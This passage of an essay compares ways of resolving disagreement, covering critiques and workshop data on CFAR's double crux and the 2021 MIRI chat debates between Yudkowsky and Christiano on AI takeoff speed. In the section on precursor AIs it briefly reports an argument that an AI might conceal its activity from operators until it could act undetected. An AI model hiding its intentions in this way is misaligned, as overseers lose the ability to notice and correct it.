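His last objection was that the benefits may come from the preconditions, since two people who are humble, curious and willing to change their minds will probably have a good conversation whatever procedure they follow. Lewis complained that when critics attacked the search for a shared crux, supporters tended to fall back on defending these habits, whose value nobody disputes. Tyre partly agrees. He writes in *The Basic Double Crux pattern* that the low-level habits of thought and conversation matter most, and that he spends most of his trainings on exercises for them.

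In the discussion that followed, Lewis proposed a simple test of whether a claimed crux is a real one. Under the strict definition, someone who gave up C would have to give up H as well, so they can't be more confident of H than of C. Someone who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, but only 60% sure of their supposed crux, that it would cause a recession, must have other reasons. Lewis offered 5-to-1 odds, in his opponents' favour, that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the technique would fail this test. A facilitator can run it in a minute by asking for both credences. Passing it proves little, however. Ines is 73% sure of H and 90% sure of the claim about chips, while Rolf is 83% sure that H is false and 90% sure that the claim is false. Both pass, yet settling the crux would close only a third of their gap on H.

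### A belief with eight supports

Sabien's essay for CFAR allows that neither person may have a single crux. Each may have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient", and he advises them to say so and continue however seems best. Changing such a person's mind would mean changing their view on at least four co-cruxes instead of one.

Suppose someone gives H odds of 1:7, or 12.5%, before considering any specific arguments, then accepts eight independent considerations in its favour, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5. The odds become 1.5⁸ ÷ 7, or about 3.7:1. Each consideration that turns out to be worthless divides the odds by 1.5, so the person's credence falls step by step.

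| Considerations that survive | Odds on H | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.7:1 | 79% |
| 7 | 2.4:1 | 71% |
| 6 | 1.6:1 | 62% |
| 5 | 1.1:1 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.7:1 | 42% |

Refuting any one of the eight reasons lowers the person's confidence in H by less than 8 percentage points, so they still believe it. They would have to give up four before they thought H less likely than not. None of the eight is a crux, although together they are the person's whole basis for believing H.

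An opponent who starts from the same 12.5% but accepts only two of the eight considerations ends up at 24%. The gap between them is 3.5 bits, nearly the same as between Ines and Rolf in the ideal case, where one answer would have closed it. Here they have six questions to settle, and settling each one closes a sixth of the gap, or about 8 percentage points at first. A session that finds one of these questions and settles it well will look like a failure to anyone who measures the gap.

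They could turn the eight considerations into one crux by asking whether at least five of them hold up. A reader commenting on Sabien's handbook chapter made a similar point, and added that the original claim, H, is always trivially a double crux, since changing your mind about H means changing your mind about H. Neither trick helps, because a useful crux has to be simpler than the belief it supports, and these questions are no easier than the original.

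Facilitators can also do damage by demanding a single crux. People with eight modest reasons will probably name the one that is easiest to explain, and opponents will then treat it as the whole case. Yudkowsky has complained that readers similarly mistook one illustrative scenario for his entire argument.

Lewis would go further. He thinks a well-informed person's belief about a hard question usually has several supports, as this one does, so anyone who discovers that theirs has only one should be alarmed and check whether experts also regard it as decisive. Two people who agree on a crux may both be giving it too much weight, and settling it could then bring them closer to agreement but further from the truth. This is a real danger for takeoff, where two people who agreed that everything depends on computing power might converge quickly and ignore regulation, competition and other factors.

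### What CFAR's staff replied

Tyre's best answer to the many-considerations argument was that several reasons can depend on one assumption that nobody has mentioned. His example was the acceleration due to gravity. You may believe that it is about 9.8 metres per second squared because of textbooks, school experiments and your trust in physics. If you then discover that you are on the Moon, all those reasons stop mattering at once, though none of them was wrong. In the model above, if all eight considerations depended on one such assumption, that assumption would be a crux even though none of the eight is, because losing it would take the person from 79% to 12.5%.

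Tyre thinks that this is common in disputes that seem hopeless, where both people accept most of the same facts but disagree about which facts matter. The signs he named include one person being astonished by something the other takes for granted, or conceding a seemingly crushing argument with little interest and no change of mind. He had seen a person agree with every point about the harm global warming would do and still not care about cutting emissions, because this person expected things to get so bad that only large-scale engineering of the climate could help.

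The takeoff debate probably has an assumption of this kind. Hanson treated economic history as a guide to AI, and Yudkowsky denied that it was one. If Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky on this, several of his arguments would lose their force together. Tyre's method might well have revealed this assumption in 2008, much sooner than the debaters found it themselves. But the method would not have helped them settle the disagreement, because the assumption is about which evidence counts.

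Sabien answered Lewis differently. He thinks most people, most of the time, do not carefully weigh many pieces of evidence. They hold a belief mainly for one reason and collect the others later, because a list of twenty reasons sounds more impressive than one. He accepted that people who work hard at weighing evidence would find fewer cruxes. This makes double crux a better tool for everyday opinions than for disputes between people who have spent a decade on the question, as Yudkowsky and Christiano have.

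Another member of CFAR's staff, who called himself Dan, told Lewis that a typical belief has many cruxes. Someone who wants to raise the top rate of tax may need to believe that inequality is too high, that the rise would do little economic harm, and that the government spends money usefully. Lewis noticed that this doesn't fit well with Sabien's picture of one main support, and that the difference affects whether you should keep looking after you find one crux. Dan advised people to look for what would change their own minds, because they know their own reasons much better than their opponents do, and to say so when the conversation turns to something that wouldn't.

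### How often double cruxes turn up

Lewis's first premise is about frequency, and Sabien agreed that it was crucial. Sabien wrote that he would value the technique highly if people could find double cruxes in 40–70% of disagreements, and less highly, but still significantly, at 25–40%. At 10–25% he would lean towards giving up on it, and below 10% he would be confused.

At its workshops, CFAR asked participants to pair off, find something they disagreed about and try the procedure for about 20 minutes, with staff on hand to help. According to Dan, 49% of the 124 people who filled in a form afterwards said they had found a double crux. The average rating for the value of the conversation was 7.8 out of 10.

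| Participants | Number | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Found a double crux | 61 | 8.08 |
| Did not clearly find one | 63 | 7.56 |
| Found a disagreement easily | 86 | 8.14 |
| Had more trouble finding a disagreement | 38 | 7.08 |

By Sabien's scale, 49% is a very good result, but the ratings barely depended on whether people found a double crux. Those who found one rated the conversation half a point higher than those who didn't, while people who easily found a disagreement rated it a full point higher than those who struggled. Having something real to disagree about seems to have mattered more than finding its crux, though neither difference can show a cause because the ratings were self-reported and there was no random assignment.

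The 49% is also hard to reconcile with a later estimate. According to a reply in the discussion under Sabien's chapter, based on CFAR instructors' experience, perhaps a third of beliefs have one dominant crux. A reader calculated that if two people's beliefs are independent, both will have such a crux about a ninth of the time. The reader reasoned that the two cruxes will match less often than that, so a true double crux should be available in no more than about 5% of disagreements. The response was that 5% "sounds about right", and that CFAR had come to care more about the spirit of double crux than about the literal procedure.

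Workshop participants may have used a looser definition than this. They were also learning a new technique from instructors they admired, and a reader in the same discussion suggested that a teacher and an eager pupil might invent a crux together and both go away satisfied. The instructors replied that this was plausible but that their estimate allowed for it. Participants also chose their own topics, and easy topics are more likely to have a simple crux. Tyre says the technique works best when two people with similar goals are deciding what to do. Takeoff is a factual dispute between people with different theories, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for an organiser. Lewis seems to have been largely right about how often double cruxes occur.

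### Reported successes and missing examples

Tyre reported seeing double crux resolve some disagreements completely, mostly between CFAR staff who knew the method very well. One pair arguing about open borders discovered that one of them thought the policy would bring nearly the same number of people to the US as the existing one. They checked some statistics, made a rough estimate, and settled the question. This is a textbook double crux because the number mattered to both people, they expected different answers, and they could check.

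Sabien said that CFAR had taught the technique to several hundred people at workshops, and to well over a thousand including short courses. It had dropped other classes that weren't useful and kept this one. He thought that critics who had only read about double crux were judging a poor written explanation of a skill learned in person. This didn't persuade Lewis, who expected glowing reports whether or not the technique worked, because the instructors had invented it, the participants had paid a good deal to be there, and everyone had enjoyed the company. He compared the instructors to a chiropractor who trusts his own experience of patients getting better.

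Outsiders kept asking for a public example that they could follow from beginning to end. The best known is a conversation between Sarah Constantin and John Salvatier before an audience at a CFAR reunion. *Gleanings from Double Crux on “The Craft is Not The Community”* (Constantin, 2017) describes their discussion of whether the rationalist community had intellectual projects worth preserving, which Constantin had doubted. Salvatier was working on how people can learn to think more creatively, and he persuaded her that the informal stage of such work, before anyone writes a paper, matters more than she had thought. They agreed that their crux was whether projects like his were making progress. He thought they were, and she still hadn't seen evidence that convinced her.

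Constantin changed her mind about something, and the two of them learned where they differed, but their main disagreement remained. Lewis wasn't sure they had found a double crux, since one successful project might not have persuaded Constantin that the whole community was productive, and Salvatier might have lost faith in his own project and still thought the community a good place to start another. Constantin's account is a summary, so readers can't see how the two reached these results. One person who watched the event commented under *Musings on Double Crux* that it had taught them more about the procedure than any essay. Another commented that neither speaker represented this listener's view, so the speakers could have changed each other's minds without addressing the points the listener cared about.

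The same commenters offered reasons for the shortage of examples. An honest conversation about why you believe something can get very personal, and claims that make sense to the other person can look absurd or offensive in public. People who change their minds in front of an audience may also lose standing. Sabien complained that no sceptic had accepted his offer to hold a double crux in public and publish the record. An organiser who wants both a frank conversation and something to publish could have the two people talk in private and then write up the result together, which is close to what Raemon suggests.

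### No controlled test

The closest thing to a controlled test of double crux is an informal comparison at one CFAR workshop. Tyre and a colleague, Lauren Lee, taught half of the group the usual double-crux class, while Sabien discussed with the other half how conversations go wrong and what makes them go well. Sabien reported that the double-crux half did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements, but he gave no numbers and didn't say how CFAR had divided the group or who judged the results. He also saw it as a problem that nobody had told his half to turn their disagreements into concrete observations or predictions.

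That could explain the whole difference. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre estimates that about 60% of the technique's power comes from being specific. If so, the workshop may have shown mainly that operationalising helps, which Lewis never denied. A fair test would teach both groups to operationalise and discuss in good faith, but only one to look for a shared crux.

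No such trial seems to have appeared. Sabien noted in the handbook chapter that double crux had "yet to receive formal study". *Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques* proposes a procedure for comparing ways of resolving disagreements, including double crux, but it is a plan put forward for comments. Lewis offered 3-to-1 odds that CFAR would publish no peer-reviewed psychology within two years, and 4-to-1 odds that any CFAR study that passed peer review would find no significant benefit on an objective measure chosen in advance.

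A trial should also include what Lewis regards as the better method, which he had watched very good philosophers use:

1. The two people notice that their credences differ a lot, and each offers the considerations that move them most.
2. They rank these by how far a change of mind about each would move someone's credence, and by how likely such a change is.
3. They discuss the considerations in that order, and move on when the next one looks more promising.

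The considerations don't have to matter equally to both people, and nobody expects to settle the whole question. Lewis added that people should often stop and read a book, which he suspects beats discussion surprisingly often. Sabien thought Lewis's method was about 85% the same as double crux, while Lewis put the overlap at 25%, because his method doesn't require any consideration to be decisive or shared. Tyre sometimes works in a similar way, listing all the key considerations on paper and taking them one at a time with a firm but gentle facilitator, because people will jump between them unless they can see their other concerns written down.

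A list like this would have shown Ines and Rolf, at the start, their credences on chips, regulation and the pace of adoption. They would have seen within the first hour that the question about chips accounted for about a third of their disagreement, and could have decided whether to spend the afternoon on it.

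## Hold a long written dialogue: the 2021 conversations

CFAR gave pairs of workshop participants a procedure and about 20 minutes. In autumn 2021, MIRI instead put some of the people who had thought longest about advanced AI into a chatroom, let them argue for weeks without a procedure, and published the transcripts. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of that time on takeoff, so readers can follow line by line how two well-informed people tried to understand each other, and where they failed.

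### Who talked about what

The conversations took place on Discord, a chat service, between 5 September and 27 November. Yudkowsky took part in all twelve threads. The other main participants were Christiano, Shulman, the alignment researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, Yudkowsky's MIRI colleague Nate Soares, the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Ajeya Cotra, who had tried to forecast advanced AI from the computing power of brains.

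| Dates in 2021 | With Yudkowsky | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5–14 September | Ngo | How hard it is to align an AI strong enough to change the world |
| 14–15 September | Christiano | Christiano's essay on takeoff |
| 18–20 September | Soares, Tallinn | How an AI might think, and might hide its intentions |
| 20–24 September | Christiano, Cotra | Predictions, brains, styles of forecasting |
| 21–22 September | Shulman | Trend lines and AI's economic effects |
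| 23 September – 2 October | Several people | Forecasting technology in general |
| 25 September, 4 October | Ngo and others | Ngo's reasons for optimism |
| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano | A new game-playing program, human intelligence |
| 6–14 November | Shah | Why an AI's good behaviour might generalise less readily than its abilities |

The logs came out between November 2021 and February 2022, and MIRI (2021) posted the first one on takeoff on 22 November. MIRI calls the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Rob Bensinger lists himself as editor in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, and the participants added some comments later, but the logs still contain the misunderstandings, false starts and bad temper.

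The takeoff thread began on 14 September, after Yudkowsky had started arguing with Ngo. From about five o'clock until half past nine, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay alone, typing objections section by section. Christiano joined at a quarter past ten, and they talked until just after midnight. They met again on 21 September with Cotra, for more than seven hours with breaks, and returned to the subject later that week and in November.

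### Before a very powerful AI, a slightly worse one

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one. That one would already be extremely useful, so its owners would sell it and the economy would change. He argued that the same applies to investment. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been enormously profitable for somebody to raise half as much for an AI that could transform the world, and sell it for those six months.

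Yudkowsky agreed that every technology has precursors but denied that they have a proportionate share of its effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile became critical, it was almost critical and produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that did the same thing at a fifth of the speed. Nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An almost finished AI might also behave differently from a finished one. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait, while one certain of hiding everything would have reason to act, so its operators might notice nothing until the end.

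The blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports a modest benchmark gain. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. The growth rate is the same in both years, but people may find the smooth curve only afterwards, once they know what to plot.

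Christiano tried to make the argument measurable by asking how long any given AI would need to go through a takeoff by itself. He expected this time to fall along a smooth curve, perhaps halving each year. Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, or about thirteen halvings. On that curve, an AI able to take off in two years would appear about thirteen years before one able to do it in two hours, and would complete its takeoff long before the faster one existed. Christiano therefore gave a two-hour takeoff essentially no chance. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would come years ahead. Christiano suggested that they could perhaps all agree that a takeoff would last at least two hours.

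Cotra then described the disagreement better than either Yudkowsky or Christiano had. Everyone accepted that GPT-3 would never take off however long it ran, so the time it would need is infinite. At some point somebody builds an AI for which that time is finite. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expects it to drop from infinity to something small, while Christiano expects it to drop to something large and then keep shrinking. Christiano said that this was probably the main disagreement, and Yudkowsky didn't dispute it.

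Cotra's remark is the best place to start for understanding what the two men disagree about. It also fits Sabien's advice that whoever is talking least should listen for misunderstandings and translate. But nobody stopped to write it down and work on it, and six minutes later they were discussing whether governments would let an AI build houses.

### Chimps, elephants and dinosaurs

Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution, unlike AI companies, wasn't selecting for usefulness. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap, but only because the managers had overlooked something obvious, a mistake competing AI companies wouldn't make.

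Yudkowsky thought this explained too little. The human brain evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, but it was general enough to build nuclear plants. Evolution changes few genes at a time, so he concluded, as in 2008, that small changes in design can add many abilities at once. He thought such changes exist whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI researchers might find one before weaker AI had spread through the economy.

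On 21 September Cotra asked Yudkowsky whether his view of takeoff would change if he came to believe that the step from chimpanzees to humans was mostly a matter of bigger brains, which is the kind of question a double-crux facilitator asks. He said that would be a pretty different world and would affect his view. Christiano did believe that the step was mostly about brain size. He and Yudkowsky seemed to have a crux that both cared about and disagreed on, and some of the evidence on it already existed.

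Yudkowsky pointed out that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours, and that a big body can support a bigger brain more easily. If size were enough, he argued, elephants or dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, so our ancestors must have had better algorithms. Christiano replied that birds are clever despite their small brains, which shows that evolution doesn't produce every trait that is possible and that an animal could support. He added that brains had been growing faster and faster among both birds and primates, so something important had changed long before the split between chimpanzees and humans.

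After about 45 minutes, Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had given reasons to believe in new algorithms between dinosaurs and humans, but none for any between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky said his model didn't require those in the same way, and apologised for misreading her question. Christiano then said he could accept some real design changes in the last stretch, as long as there were around ten similar ones further back. Yudkowsky asked about 27 in the last stretch and 243 before it. Christiano said "sure", but soon added that 27 wasn't plausible. Yudkowsky wrote that he was confused about cruxes again.

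The apparent crux had mostly disappeared. This was progress, because they now knew they disagreed less about human evolution than either had thought. But learning this had taken a large part of an afternoon, and their views on takeoff had not changed.

In November, Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to evolution. Yudkowsky imagined an investor who wants faster cheetahs and can copy the tricks of any other species. Such an investor would study falcons and ignore humans until very late, because for most of human history people were slower than cheetahs. Yudkowsky concluded that a sensible investor could overlook the line that is about to win. Christiano objected that humans are very good at breeding animals. He said the important question was whether a half-finished general AI already helps the people improving the robots, and he thought it would. They took about a quarter of an hour to agree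 on what the cheetahs, the humans and the investor each stood for.

### Innovation or industry

During the September session, Yudkowsky said that a basic difference between him and Christiano was whether general AI would be more like an innovation or more like a performance measure for a whole large industry. Christiano agreed that this was a big part of their disagreement.

Christiano argued that when a field makes a lot of money, many people work in it and try every improvement that looks worthwhile. The easy gains disappear, so further progress consists of many small steps that average out into a fairly smooth line. A new idea can still produce a sudden jump, but mostly in fields where few people work because little money is at stake. Jumps get rarer as a technology becomes important and turns into an industry. Christiano expected AI to resemble computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, cars,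 trains and solar panels, and thought Yudkowsky was predicting something like nuclear weapons. He considered even nuclear weapons an extreme case, though less extreme than what Yudkowsky expected. By his estimate, the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and the atomic bomb took a couple of per cent of the American total. He also thought that another few years and a few tens of billions of dollars would have made the bomb significantly better, though not beyond recognition.

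Yudkowsky replied that the important work often happens just outside where everyone is competing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane cost almost nothing compared with the money spent on other ways of travelling. Companies were investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other team of about fifteen people with Google's chips was building a system like it. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea that people innovate because they believe in "secrets", things that can be known but that few people know yet. He said there are no secrets about AI in Christiano's picture, where nobody spends a billion dollars on the key path before somebody else has spent a hundred million on it. Yudkowsky accepted that this might happen, as it roughly does in chip manufacturing, but objected to treating it as the default.

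This let them compare predictions of how much money would be going into AI by the time of a takeoff. Christiano put current spending at about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and expected trillions by then. He said that a jump from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would bring his view closer to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky said that single projects costing more than $50 billion would start to look a little like the world Christiano expected. He thought a figure of $10 trillion would be perhaps twenty times as likely if Christiano was right, which is about 4.3 bits of evidence.

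They used Discord's spoiler function to hide some of these estimates, because Yudkowsky had complained that he couldn't ignore a number once he had seen it. Behind his spoiler, he guessed that Christiano's hidden figure would be something like $10 trillion. Christiano's hidden text described $100 billion spent on training one model, and much more across the industry. After reading the guess, Christiano put the whole project, including chips and data centres, at about $10 trillion, and said he often thought in that range. This isn't a clean test, because Christiano had already seen the guess, but it suggests that Yudkowsky understood the scale of Christiano's view better than his comments on the essay suggested.

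The innovation-or-industry contrast is more useful than the evolutionary comparisons because it comes in degrees. For any AI system, people can look up how many researchers were working on the problem beforehand and how much they spent. They can't look up whether the last step to general AI will come from the crowded part of the field. Alexander calls trading precedents back and forth "reference class tennis", and thinks both men tried hard to avoid it without quite succeeding. He notes that Yudkowsky had listed most of the same precedents in a 2013 paper and concluded that they contradicted one another.

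### How far ahead of trend was AlphaZero?

Yudkowsky often cited AlphaGo as proof that AI progress comes in jumps. In the September session, Christiano said that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. A stone is the gap in strength between amateurs that one extra stone at the start of the game makes up for. By 2012 the best programs played like strong amateurs. AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger about four years later, and extra computing power explained one of those stones, so he thought it was close to the trend. Its successor AlphaZero then gained about eight more. He first estimated that AlphaZero was six years ahead of the trend, then reduced that to five because he thought DeepMind's method of rating its programs overstated their strength.

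Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones in hindsight because they made the line look smooth. He wanted Elo, the rating scale used in chess, which predicts how often one player beats another. Christiano explained that by a stone he simply meant a fixed difference in Elo, about 230 points, and that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But he also went back and redid the sum:

- AlphaZero was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012.
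- The older trend was about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years' worth of progress.
- Five years had passed, so AlphaZero was 11 years ahead.
- At least two of the 11 came from faster hardware during play, and ratings from games a program plays against itself exaggerate the gaps at the top, which suggested seven to nine years.

His best guess after weighing everything was about ten years, which he agreed was a lot bigger than five. He also admitted he had understated how much of the gap AlphaGo itself had to close to reach the level of Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016.

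For a session without any procedure, this was as good a correction as an organiser could hope for. After an objection to the measure, Christiano recalculated in public within two hours, and the answer doubled, which counted against his own side. This didn't change his main view, because the size of the jump was never a crux for him. He already expected jumps in fields where few people had worked, and Go was such a field until DeepMind arrived with a large team and much more hardware. He said that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI research resembled AlphaZero, but he denied that it did.

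AlphaGo's place on a graph drawn afterwards wasn't quite a crux for Yudkowsky either. He cared more about how surprising AlphaGo had been at the time. He recalled that skilled forecasters had given it a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he hadn't disagreed. He asked whether Christiano had been on record as predicting the win, and Christiano offered to search his old comments.

The same pattern came back in November with EfficientZero, a smaller program that learned to play Atari games from far less experience than its predecessors. Yudkowsky thought that the result, if true, flatly refuted Christiano's view as applied to current AI, because DeepMind had worked on the same problem. Christiano guessed that the improvement was about fourfold over a year, after twofold and fourfold gains in the previous two years, and that DeepMind hadn't been aiming at this particular test, where a small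 academic group held the previous record. He would have given an event like this at least a 10% chance, so he didn't think it was strong evidence against his view. He did accept that it was evidence for someone whose predictions were only a bit more spread out than his own.

Ngo asked why DeepMind would neglect a benchmark if it believed that learning quickly from little experience was on the road to general AI. Christiano's reply made his position clearer than it had been in September. He ranked areas of AI by how crowded they were, with Atari learning near the bottom and the language and vision models of 2021 much higher. He said any line of work that leads to a takeoff will have more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021. If one clever idea produced a big application in a field that uncrowded, it would seriously challenge his view. Yudkowsky had spent two months trying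 to find out what would challenge it, and he thought part of the trouble was that Christiano rarely said which concrete events did or didn't fit his view.

### Regulation and the missing test

Christiano measured takeoff by world output, but Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep AI's effect on output small. He argued that governments would already have opened their borders and let people build houses if doubling output were such a priority. A car that drives itself correctly in 99% of situations could be very valuable in a new city designed for it, but nobody is allowed to build such a city.

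Christiano and Cotra thought that he was looking at the wrong industries. Housing and health care would be slow on any view of takeoff. They expected growth to start in factories, chips, solar panels, shipping and research, which face fewer rules. Cotra's example was Google, which already used machine learning to divide work among its own chips without asking anyone's permission.

Yudkowsky conceded that if AI gave much more help across the whole cycle of making chips, this would be a more important part of a takeoff than he usually pictured. He gave a hypothetical example in which world output rose by only 10% because the production of computing power, at 2.5% of the economy, had quadrupled. Christiano expected hardware and software together to reach 10–20% of the economy by the time AI took over the work of improving AI. Both seem to have been able to recognise the growth of the computing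 sector to a tenth of the economy as the start of a takeoff. If they had discussed that sector from the beginning instead of world output, they might have found more common ground or a sharper difference.

Towards midnight on 14 September, Christiano wrote down his main update from the conversation. He now understood that Yudkowsky thought somebody could come out of nowhere with an AI that ended the world, but didn't expect anyone to do so with one that earned a lot of money, because of regulation and general sluggishness. Christiano thought this made Yudkowsky's position more consistent. It also removed most of the ways to test it, since money had been their only general measure of whether an AI mattered. Christiano liked the rest of the model no better, and called Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a sudden threshold "bonkers". They then tried to find something to bet on, but didn't manage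 it that night.

### Where they lost each other

Yudkowsky reported failing an ideological Turing test (ITT) while reading the essay. Christiano had written that people could already build an AI able to learn anything given enough time, but don't bother because it would be uselessly slow. Yudkowsky replied, "I cannot pass the ITT of the author", and said he didn't see what this had to do with how fast a takeoff would be.

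Two hours in the same chatroom helped Yudkowsky understand Christiano's view a little better. By a quarter to eleven he could say how Christiano would explain AlphaGo. DeepMind had spent heavily on a neglected problem, and nobody could do the same with general AI because everyone would already be spending what they could afford. Christiano confirmed that this was his view. An hour later Yudkowsky asked him, yes or no, whether his view ruled out a world-ending prototype from an odd corner of the field. Christiano said yes, as long as they could define what counted as an odd corner.

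They had more trouble with vocabulary. "You think in a different language than I do," Yudkowsky wrote ten minutes after Christiano arrived, and later he complained that particular sentences weren't in "Eliezer-language". He doubted he could translate the phrase "roughly as fast as the humans". This reflected a real disagreement about measurement. Christiano needs a measure of the speed of AI progress to say when AI begins to contribute as much to that progress as people do. Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis of that graph could be. Christiano suggested the computing power needed to do a fixed task, which falls each year, or the quality of results for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. Without a shared measure, "progress will be smooth" had a definite meaning for Christiano but very little for Yudkowsky.

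Both men were openly irritated. Yudkowsky ended his comments on the essay by saying that he was tired, had lost a lot of hope and no longer had the energy for calm arguments. Christiano said he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky didn't understand him, wasn't trying, or was being annoying for effect. He was angriest that Yudkowsky kept claiming credit by saying that reality took people like Christiano by surprise. Christiano thought that anyone who said so ought to make predictions beforehand. In November he wrote that he knew Yudkowsky couldn't operate his model and that he had mostly given up on that.

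They may also have chosen a question that was not either man's main concern. When Yudkowsky allowed for the sake of argument that world output might double before the end, he replied that everyone still dies. Christiano said his reasons for worrying about AI were nearly independent of takeoff speed. Alexander explains that if takeoff will be fast, researchers need the theory of alignment ready in advance, and if it will be slow, it is worthwhile to try to influence governments and companies. But the thread seldom touched on these practical choices, so neither man had much reason to expect that changing his mind would change what he did.

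### What participants and readers made of it

After the last log, five participants (Yudkowsky, Christiano, Ngo, Soares and Shah) took questions on LessWrong. Most questions were about other topics, such as how to start a career in alignment or whether anyone had tried to hire the mathematician Terence Tao. One reader who had just finished all the logs had only one question left, perhaps "now what?"

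In a few exchanges, participants did reflect on the method. Ngo had concluded that different attitudes to very general concepts were holding him and Yudkowsky back, as they had Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008, and that more debate would probably run into the same obstacle. He thought people should instead try to understand Yudkowsky's view well enough to derive his conclusions for themselves, explain them in a new way, and look for clearer cruxes there. A reader asked why Yudkowsky described what he really expected while the others seemed to say things that were merely possible. Christiano answered that he did have a full picture of the future, made of probabilities, and that stories that fit everything neatly usually turn out wrong. He blamed the difficulty on moderate differences in how they think and large differences in how they communicate. He also thought Yudkowsky was overselling his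 way of thinking, which had drawn Christiano into the discussion.

None of the participants gave a credence on fast takeoff both before and after the conversations. In September, Cotra asked Christiano and Yudkowsky for their probabilities on takeoffs lasting from two hours to two years. Christiano answered "no way" for two hours, and Yudkowsky didn't answer with numbers. Christiano, who defended the slow view, later told Alexander that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, a degree of uncertainty that a reader of the logs could easily miss.

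Somebody posted a survey under the first takeoff log, asking readers to place themselves on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky) before and after reading. Among the 35 people who answered, the mean rose from 5.2 to 6.06 and the median from 5 to 7. This is more than anyone learned from the 2011 vote, but it is still weak evidence because respondents chose themselves, probably filled in both numbers after reading, and had no comparison group.

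The commenters gave a plausible explanation that had little to do with who was right. Yudkowsky argued at length in this log, and by the time Christiano arrived they were mostly describing their views to find a bet. One commenter noted that people predictably move towards whatever they have just read, which breaks the rule that you shouldn't expect your beliefs to move in a particular direction. Another found the arguments new and partly persuasive but had expected better ones, and thought a careful reader might therefore end up less convinced of Yudkowsky's conclusion. A third said the log was too confusing to change their mind, since they still couldn't state either man's model.

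Alexander, who had read the 2008 debate as it happened, gave the chimpanzee comparison less weight afterward because Christiano had persuaded him that AI companies would not leave easy gains unused as evolution had. He also remarked that Yudkowsky often brought up chimpanzees despite saying he preferred reasoning about how AI works to using analogies. One careful reader of the MIRI threads found the second Ngo conversation frustrating because it spent too long on how people ought to reason and Ngo seldom said what he believed.

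### The format

Live chat let the participants correct mistakes quickly. In 2008 it took about a month for Hanson to put a number on Yudkowsky's claim and for Yudkowsky to reject it, whereas in 2021 a similar misreading seldom lasted more than an hour. But people also lost track of subjects in chat. Three people typed at once, answers arrived after the discussion had moved on, and Christiano remarked that Discord wasn't a great place for threaded conversations. Chat also encouraged people to use whatever figures they could produce on the spot. Christiano's first estimate for AlphaZero was off by half, and he checked it only because Yudkowsky was suspicious of the metric.

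A firm facilitator might have kept them on Cotra's statement of the disagreement, or asked for both men's credences a second time, but nobody had that job. Cotra did some of it well, but she was a participant who mostly agreed with Christiano and, as Alexander mentions, is married to him. Soares did something similar in the Ngo threads, and the reader who found those threads frustrating wished he had been more heavy-handed in choosing topics and holding people to them.

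Publication also had drawbacks and benefits. Both men wrote with readers in mind, and Yudkowsky spoke of what a "Wise Reader" should be impressed by. Many of their sharpest exchanges were about who deserved credit for the past, which matters more with an audience. But the participants could correct the record before publication. In the published log of 21 September, Bensinger notes that a forecast Cotra had attributed to Yudkowsky, a better than two-thirds chance of doom by 2030, came from a misunderstanding.

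Shah ran the most careful test of understanding in the series, by email. In November he sent Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their debate for his newsletter and asked them to check it. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument", because he had shaped his answers to Ngo's questions, and to a sentence that seemed to allow only one kind of solution. Ngo said he had been talking about a wider class of AI than Shah's term "narrow AI" suggested. Shah asked what he should write instead, revised the text and published it. Shah still disagreed with Yudkowsky, but Ngo and Yudkowsky had each corrected a written summary of his own position, which Christiano and Yudkowsky never did for each other.

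The series' length may have limited its audience more than anything else. By LessWrong's count it came to 198,846 words, as long as a substantial novel, and a commenter asked whether anyone would invest in summarising it. The person who wrote MIRI's short index didn't plan to, but hoped readers would write partial summaries giving their own view. One reader who wanted to summarise more of the threads had found them through Alexander's essay.

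## Turn the disagreement into predictions and bets

Christiano joined the 2021 conversations because he wanted Yudkowsky to make predictions on the record. He feared that otherwise they would both look back in five years and say events had favoured their own view, as they already did about 2015 to 2020. A bet prevents this if both people give a probability beforehand for something outsiders can check. Whoever gave the higher probability to what happens gains credit, however the other explains it afterwards.

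The two men looked for bets in September, in November and in comment threads on LessWrong. They agreed on one, about a mathematics competition.

### The bets that failed in 2021

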